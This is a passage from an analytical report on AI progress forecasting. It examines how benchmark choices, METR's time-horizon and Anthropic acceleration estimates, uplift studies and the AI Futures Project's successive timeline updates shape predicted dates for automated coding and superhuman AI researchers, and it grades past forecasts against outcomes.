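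Faulty answer keys have the opposite effect: they understate growth, which would make forecasts late. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors can keep scores below 100%, but their basic formula does not include such a ceiling. Suppose 10% of the items on the hard benchmark above are impossible to get right. If a model improves from 50% to 90% on the valid items, it has gained 20 points of ability, but its score rises from 45% to 81%, which the formula converts to a gain of 15 points.

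### Epoch AI's evidence of an acceleration

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested this more carefully on four measures. It fitted eight shapes of growth to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each shape predicted the later data. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

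The fourth measure, built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration, even though a computer grades WeirdML too. This complicates Epoch AI's caution that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are hard to verify. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained for those conditions. Companies' training choices may therefore matter more than whether a computer can grade the task. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

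The agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because a burst of training in programming and mathematics would raise all three at once.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's July 2025 study gives some idea of whether AI progresses at the same pace in different fields. METR took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long their tasks take people, and calculated time horizons from published scores. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months.

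Horizons for visual computer use, such as finding and changing a setting by clicking through menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, a forecast for work that depends on these skills should be 21 to 27 months later than one for programming, whatever the target horizon. The gap may partly reflect poor tools, since OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

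Self-driving progressed much more slowly. Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that pace, seven doublings take almost 12 years, compared with 28 months at four months per doubling. Self-driving was also the only field in the study where METR used data from real operation instead of a benchmark. This doesn't prove that benchmarks overstate growth, because driving differs from office work in many ways, but METR thought it plausible that people create benchmarks in fields that are about to progress rapidly.

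METR's exclusion rule, described earlier, narrowed the selection further. It left out benchmarks where β was below 0.25 for more than half the models, so METR's finding of similar trends applies only to fields where longer tasks are clearly harder.

The rule does not obviously favour fields where AI is strong. It excluded video understanding, where the length of a video had little effect on success and models could already answer most questions about hour-long videos. The trends may have been distorted more by METR's assumption of a β of 0.6 for benchmarks with only an overall score. On science questions, the strongest models had flatter curves than this value implies, so the assumption made their horizons grow too quickly.

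### METR's estimate for Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

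These differences have a large effect on forecast dates. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's earlier figures, puts the old trend at about 15.5 points a year. The table shows how long a gain of 30 points would take at each pace.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the old trend | Months to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 23 |
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 21 |
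| All developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 12 (8 to 15) |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 8 |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In that case, 1.4 is the better estimate. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did. Their scores would then be a poor standard for comparison, and the 1.9 estimate would still hold.

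The pace also depends on whether scores jumped once or started rising faster. Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. In Anthropic's earlier data, the rate of increase rose by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend starts at Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6. If scores only jumped once, growth would return to its old pace, and 30 further points would still take 23 months.

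Results from unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a jump at Mythos with no change of pace. But the unreleased models continued along the steeper line, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old slope also matched the published points well. At that rate, adding 30 points would take 14 months, only two months longer than METR's main estimate.

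### How assumptions about task difficulty drive the range

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR found most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

The assumption matters because an index has to convert percentage scores into estimates of ability. If a model passes every task below its level of ability and fails the rest, its score is the share of tasks below that level. A small gain in ability then raises the score a lot where many tasks are bunched at one level of difficulty, while the same rise requires a large gain where tasks are spread thinly.

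The ECI's logistic formula corresponds to a particular spread of difficulty, with most tasks in the middle and fewer towards the extremes. The table applies four spreads to a model family that scores 50%, 75%, 90% and 96.4% in successive years. It gives each year's gain in ability, with the first year's gain set to 1.

| Spread of task difficulty | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
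| Even across the range | 1 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Normal bell curve | 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Logistic, as in the ECI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Many extreme tasks (t-distribution, two degrees of freedom) | 1 | 1.31 | 2.02 |

The same scores can therefore show a slowdown, steady progress or a doubling of the pace. The four versions differ most near the top, where an extra percentage point represents very different amounts of ability depending on the version. This is a problem for AECI because Anthropic's benchmarks are, as METR noted, increasingly saturated. Harder benchmarks would help, but perhaps not immediately, because Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks when few models have scored well on them.

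### What readers cannot check

METR also considered evidence beyond AECI. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

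Some of this evidence might have settled whether using gradable tasks had biased the result. METR saw data from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Prediction accuracy can be measured on any text, so nobody has to choose tasks that a computer can grade. If the redacted pretraining data showed a similar acceleration, the choice of benchmarks would be a much less likely explanation for the result. Even that might not settle the question, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

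METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Readers have to trust METR on this too, because Anthropic also redacted the reasons for this judgement, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

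The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

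### Could selection explain the acceleration?

If selection explains the whole acceleration, AI must have kept improving at the old pace on hard-to-grade work while speeding up on gradable tasks. With progress on gradable tasks at 1.9 times the old trend, the gap between the two would have widened by about 14 points in a year. If five points still equal one doubling of the time horizon, AI's lag on hard-to-grade work would have grown about sevenfold in that year. METR's merge study, described in the previous section, found a sevenfold gap between tests and maintainers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so if selection is the whole explanation, the same measurement today should give a nearly fiftyfold gap.

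Nobody has published that measurement. All the models in the merge study came out before the acceleration began. Naam's comparison of benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's internal work found a widening gap between June and October 2026, but it mixes different kinds of working hours. METR's grades for AI-designed evaluations improved over the past year, so AI has improved at at least one kind of hard-to-grade work, but the grades don't show whether that improvement has sped up.

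Companies may also have tuned their models to benchmarks more than they used to. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR listed such overfitting among the reasons its estimate might be too high, along with Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025. Tuning would create a false acceleration only if it increased after October 2025.

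METR's time horizon gives some reason to doubt the full factor of 1.9. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the old AECI trend implies a doubling about every four months and the new trend about every two. METR's longer task suite, introduced in November, gave a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The comparison is loose because AECI uses different benchmarks from the ECI and includes unreleased models, and because a horizon trend that covers several years averages out recent changes. Still, growth in the time horizon has not obviously sped up as much as growth in AECI, although a computer can grade most of the tasks behind both.

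Evidence that selection is not the whole explanation comes mainly from inside Anthropic. The unreleased models followed the steeper trend, and METR based its conclusion partly on data other than benchmark scores. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. The finding is therefore strongest for forecasts about such tasks, and there is little basis for applying the same factor to research judgement or management.

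METR now has its own index, MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues included in their capability update of 20 November. The update also covers judgement-heavy work that METR's staff graded themselves. An index can correct for the selection of gradable tasks only if results from such work count towards the score and graders assess enough old and new models to estimate a trend. With results for just the newest models, it could show how far AI lags on this work but not whether the lag is growing.

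## How the AI Futures Project changed its inputs from time horizons to measured speed-ups

Between December 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project published four forecasts of when AI would automate the work of AI companies. The first two relied on METR's time horizon. The group then looked for inputs that avoided the time horizon's weaknesses, but the new inputs also had measurement problems.

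### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a model to replace the ones behind AI 2027. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that, working alone with 5% of an AI company's computing power, would get as much done as the company's human coders would without AI.

A forecaster chooses the current doubling time of the 80% time horizon and the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model converts the required horizon into effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It then simulates how soon a company will reach that amount, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

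Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the required horizon at three years of work. The 125-year requirement mentioned earlier also comes from this model. Both are far longer than any task in METR's suite, so the forecasters had to imagine an extended suite with similar tasks that take people years.

The required horizon also has to allow for any difference between benchmark tasks and real work. If an AI needs a one-year horizon on real work, and tests overstate horizons sevenfold as in METR's merge study, it needs a seven-year horizon on METR's scale. The forecasters set the required horizon by judgement, so the size of this allowance was also a judgement. Kokotajlo did not know whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed.

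The most influential input is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Measured in calendar time, if the current doubling takes D and each later one takes g times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

D · (1 − g^n)/(1 − g)

If g is 1, every doubling takes D, so n doublings take nD. If g is below 1, growth is superexponential, and the horizon becomes infinite after time D/(1 − g). The forecasters preferred the superexponential version because they expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which an exponential trend can't represent.

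Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 27 minutes, METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.5, and the current doubling time is 5.5 months. The horizon would reach one working year after about 12 doublings and 125 working years after about 19.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Years until a 1-year horizon | Years until a 125-year horizon | Date of a 125-year horizon, starting in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
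| 15% shorter | 2.6 | 2.9 | Late 2028 |
| 10% shorter | 3.3 | 4.0 | Late 2029 |
| 5% shorter | 4.2 | 5.7 | Mid-2031 |
| The same | 5.5 | 8.7 | Mid-2034 |
| 5% longer | 7.3 | 14.0 | Late 2039 |

The full model is at least as sensitive to this parameter. Thomas Kwa calculated in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing it alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter also determines how much the required time horizon affects the forecast. Requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of one year adds about eight months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, but more than three years if doublings stay the same length.

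METR's data isn't enough to tell whether growth is superexponential. Kokotajlo leaned against treating the faster growth since 2024 as superexponential, because other benchmarks had sped up too. He thought a better explanation was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace. Switching to a purely exponential trend delayed his modelled date by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, the exponential version gave 2030.

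The choice of success threshold also affected the forecast. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did. Most of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding, and from modelling the inputs to research differently. About 0.6 years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. The group acknowledged that this ignored Opus 4.5's strong 50% horizon. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 may account for part of those 0.6 years.

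### What changed in April 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's new task suite, TH1.1, and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

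This change reflected both new evidence about AI and changes in METR's measurements. The old doubling time of 5.5 months almost matches METR's estimate of 165 days from its first suite. METR's new suite, TH1.1, had already lowered that estimate to 131 days, or 4.3 months, before Opus 4.6 came out. The new suite alone could therefore account for all of Lifland's reduction and most of Kokotajlo's.

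The next table applies Kokotajlo's changes one at a time to a simple exponential trend that starts from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes.

| Change | Where it came from | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time from 5.5 to 4.3 months | New task suite | 16 months sooner |
| Doubling time from 4.3 to 4 months | New models and further analysis | 4 months sooner |
| Required horizon from 3 years to 1 | Judgement about Opus 4.6 | 6 months sooner |
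| Starting from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes | New model | 3 months sooner |

In this calculation, the new suite accounts for more than half of the total. The published median moved by only about 18 months because the actual model is superexponential, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the new suite accounts for a similar share of that change, roughly ten of the 18 months came from measuring mostly the same models with different tasks.

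That doesn't make the update a mistake, since METR had removed faulty tasks and added longer ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues also had evidence from outside METR's suite. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Both forecasters used a longer doubling time than the 89 days METR had estimated for models released since 2024. But anyone who read the April update as 18 months' worth of surprising AI progress would have overestimated the surprise.

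### Forecasting from the speed-up instead

Kokotajlo had written in December that a regular series of good studies of coding uplift would be a much better basis for forecasts. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds people up, so an uplift of 2 means programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it.

By August the group was willing to try this with imperfect data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) named two "huge weaknesses" of the time horizon. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. The group kept the time horizon as one input and added uplift and revenue. Each forecaster used a weighted mixture of the three, giving the most weight to uplift.

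The simplest version of the uplift method has three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

T = t0 + D · log2((U* − 1)/(U0 − 1))

U0 is today's uplift, U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and D is the doubling time of the excess (uplift minus 1). Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that U* was 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so on these estimates the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

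The forecast date depends much less on the required uplift than it did on the required horizon. Using the full model's required uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each.

The uncertainty is now in the starting point, today's uplift. If that uplift is close to 1, a small change in it causes a large proportional change in the excess over 1. This table keeps the target at 20 and varies the other two numbers.

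| Uplift in August 2026 | Date if the excess doubles every 5 months | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 1.7 | August 2028 | January 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

All the starting values in the table come from evidence that Kokotajlo considered. The lowest two come from a METR experiment, 1.7 is researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research as a whole, and 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

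The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows exponentially with its models' scores on the ECI. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Measuring revenue requires no human baselines or answer keys, but revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The group expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold. This expected slowdown alone adds 4 to 10 months to the time revenue takes to grow a hundredfold.

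The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and all three used the same simulation of how quickly effective compute would grow. The forecasters admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output first.

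The August medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple model's date, partly because uplift grows faster in the full model as AI approaches full automation of coding. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, which the group had not made clear before.

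### How much does AI speed up programmers?

METR (2026) tried to measure directly how much AI speeds up developers. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

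With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time, an uplift of about 1.2, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no speed-up, and the uplift formula gives no date if there is none.

METR thought the true effect was probably larger because developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. Some people refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand, and another completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing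 to work without AI.

Selection like this can change the forecast a lot. Suppose developers hold back a fifth of their work from an experiment, and AI makes them four times as fast at that work and saves 4% of their time on the rest. Their true uplift is 1.22, but the experiment would measure 1.04. In the simple model, with five months per doubling, using the lower figure makes the forecast a year too late.

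A reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found some sign of this pattern. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The developer who benefited most had a speed-up of 25%, still far below Kokotajlo's factor of 2. Either the missing tasks and developers were very different, or AI company staff with newer models benefited much more than open-source developers did in late 2025. The experiment can't show which. Its timings were also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited.

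Surveys, by contrast, can overstate the speed-up. In METR's first experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. If AI company staff overstate their speed-up in the same way, an uplift of 4 is too high and a forecast that starts from it is too early.

If staff exaggerated by a constant factor, the growth rate would not change. For example, if they always reported twice the true excess (the uplift above 1), the forecast date would be off by one doubling time, or five months. The AI Futures Project relied on this when it used the surveys to estimate the doubling time. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months.

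However, the two figures describe different groups. The 1.25 was the median among people selected from Claude Code's 30 heaviest users, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. Kwa (2026) gives 4 as the median in a survey from March 2026, so the type of average may not matter much, but the selection of heavy users could. If AI helped them more than other staff, the early figure was too high for the company as a whole, and the true doubling time was even shorter than the two figures imply.

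The second survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the long-term AECI trend, so the forecasters also treated the seven months as about 12 and a half months of ordinary progress. This lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

That adjustment makes sense if Mythos Preview was a temporary jump. But it implies that progress had been 1.8 times as fast as usual, which is close to the pace METR later estimated for Anthropic since October 2025. If the faster pace continues, the forecasters should have kept the two-month doubling time. An uplift of 2 would then grow to 20 by about the end of April 2027, a year sooner than under Kokotajlo's numbers.

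The amount of code that programmers produce is a third source of evidence. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used a standard economic model to work out what this implied for researchers, who also have to read, think and plan experiments. If they spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with anything else, their total output rises by:

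8^0.5 = 2.8

This result barely changes if code and other research work are closer complements or closer substitutes. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose, the result falls further, to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

Forecasters also have to distinguish between different kinds of speed-up. In Kwa's basic calculation, AI makes coding 8 times as fast and researchers 2.8 times as productive. Overall research progress also depends on computing power, and becomes only 1.8 times as fast under a formula Kwa takes from Greenblatt. The three-parameter model would need a little over 7 months to go from 8 to 20, but 17 months to go from 2.8 to 20. A forecaster who compares one kind of speed-up with a target defined for another can therefore be wrong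 by most of a year, even if the data are correct.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's model from February 2026 also doesn't use time horizons, and it has eight parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33. It tracks the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can automate, which rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks, which are the bottleneck, so the speed-up of research labour is 1/(1 − f).

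Kwa assumed that AI could automate 25% to 50% of tasks in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. For automation to rise from 50% to 73%, effective compute would have to grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold. These were educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. The median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032.

That date is closer to the AI Futures Project's than it looks, because 99% automation implies a speed-up of 100, while Kokotajlo's target for an Automated Coder was a speed-up of 20, which corresponds to 95% automation in Kwa's model. Going from 95% to 99% takes nearly two years in that model if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa assumed for early 2026, and the other parameters are near the middle of their ranges. Kwa's model also covers all AI research and assumes that AI never automates quite everything, which he chose to be conservative.

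The speed of automation matters more in this model than its current level. At the same growth rate, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about three years with Kwa's fastest assumption and more than eight with the slowest. Starting at 50% instead of 25% saves little more than a year. Repeated uplift studies would help estimate the speed. Kwa also suggests guessing the mix of tasks and applying time horizons to them. That would bring back the gap between benchmarks and real work, so Kwa proposes a correction factor.

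### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August update, the group changed its forecasts again because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development. Such an AI would make even a company's best human researchers unnecessary, so it is a more advanced milestone than the Automated Coder. In August, even Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the earliest dates, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

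METR's report was the biggest single reason. The forecasters used METR's figures for the acceleration and for AI's share of it to conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
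|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

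The earliest date comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the August model. Selecting them makes sense if the speed-up of 1.7 is accurate. If that figure is too high, the selection favours simulations in which AI is already unusually good at research, and the resulting date is too early. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the simulations selected for the 1.7 speed-up alone.

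The forecasters took the filtered model's failure to anticipate METR's result as a sign that the model was wrong. They looked for possible causes but reached no firm conclusion.

The AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 depends on the METR choices described in the previous section. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, METR's main estimate of 1.9 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.72. The all-developer estimate of 1.4 gives 1.32, and the full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives 1.08 to 2.5. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, the main estimate would give 1.45.

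How much the error matters depends on whether it affects the growth rate. Suppose the AI-driven speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, and a forecaster wants to know when progress will be five times as fast as it would be without AI. The table compares the group's figures with two ways of applying the 1.4 estimate.

| Assumption | Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Time from November to a fivefold speed-up |
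|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate is right | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | 8 months |
| May and November are both too high | 1.09 | 1.32 | 3.3 months | 12 months |
| Only November is too high | 1.2 | 1.32 | 8.8 months | 32 months |

If both figures are too high by the same proportion, the forecast is about four months too early. If only the later figure is too high, for example because Anthropic recently began tuning its models more closely to benchmarks, the forecast is two years too early.

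Some of the evidence behind the new forecasts also overlaps. Lorica notes that METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's employee surveys along with its data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. The AI Futures Project's estimates from self-reported productivity and from METR's assessment may therefore share some of the same exaggeration. The productivity method gives the latest date in the table, but the group warned that staff reports could still make that date too early.

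Even with the new inputs, the forecast still depends on gradable tasks. METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, while a superhuman AI researcher needs research taste, good judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. In August, the AI Futures Project had already raised some estimates of how quickly AI acquires this skill because of early results from P-Zero Research. Those results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks, but the tasks had checkable answers. If research taste improves more slowly on problems without checkable answers, the 2027 forecast is too early, even if METR is right about how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

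## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Nobody can check the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts before 2027, but the dates of some older forecasts have passed. Most of these were made about a year ahead and were about benchmark scores or time horizons.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

The largest set of such forecasts comes from the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly on X and through its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey therefore reflects the views of people who already expected fast progress, not those of the public or AI researchers in general.

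The table leaves out SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was seven points too high. It gives each error as the extra time the median forecast would take to reach the actual result if it continued at the same pace. For public concern, where the forecast was too high, it gives the extra time the actual trend would take to reach the forecast.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in time | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
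|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 11 months late | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4 months late | 86% |
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Under a month late | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | Under a month late | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 6 months late | 58% |
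| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Over 3 years early | 73% |

Respondents did better on benchmarks, except Cybench, than on the other two questions. They were most overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome. Well-calibrated intervals would have contained it about 80% of the time.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many thought the tasks looked hard and had not extended the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions attracts scrutiny.

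The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised the level for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, though the median respondent had given that only a 30% chance. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

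Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey despite overestimating nearly every benchmark and predicting too little revenue, about $17 billion. Cotra believed she had made the opposite mistake in earlier years, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating AI's usefulness, but had not recorded clear predictions then.

### How fast reality is moving compared with AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario made dozens of numerical predictions, and its authors have graded the ones that have come due. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, gave each a pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality is on schedule and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form, the multiplier is:

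m = (time the scenario takes to reach a value) / (time reality takes to reach it)

For example, the scenario has the leading AI company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so m for valuation is about one-third. Its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion, so m for revenue is slightly above 1.

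In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They based that figure on averaging within categories of prediction first, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this method a worse indicator.

The multiplier for a single metric can be just as uncertain. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's original published curve, which contained an error. Coding and research uplift was behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, before the scenario began. The group itself supplied the forecast, the starting point and the outcome for that metric.

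By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of this increase may come from the choice of metrics, because the group removed old predictions from the August grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these, a predicted SWE-bench Verified score of 85%, had been among the worst misses, as the best model scored 74.5%.

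A forecaster converts a pace, m, into a date by dividing the scenario's remaining time by m. AI 2027 places full automation of coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of that year, 33 months after it.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
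| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of metrics and averages therefore moves the first date by about a year. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. They moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for this. In August, Kokotajlo gave the method little weight and moved the forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier because of it.

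Mowshowitz concluded instead in November that if AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR's assessment suggests, then AI development is several months ahead of what AI 2027 forecast on that measure.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

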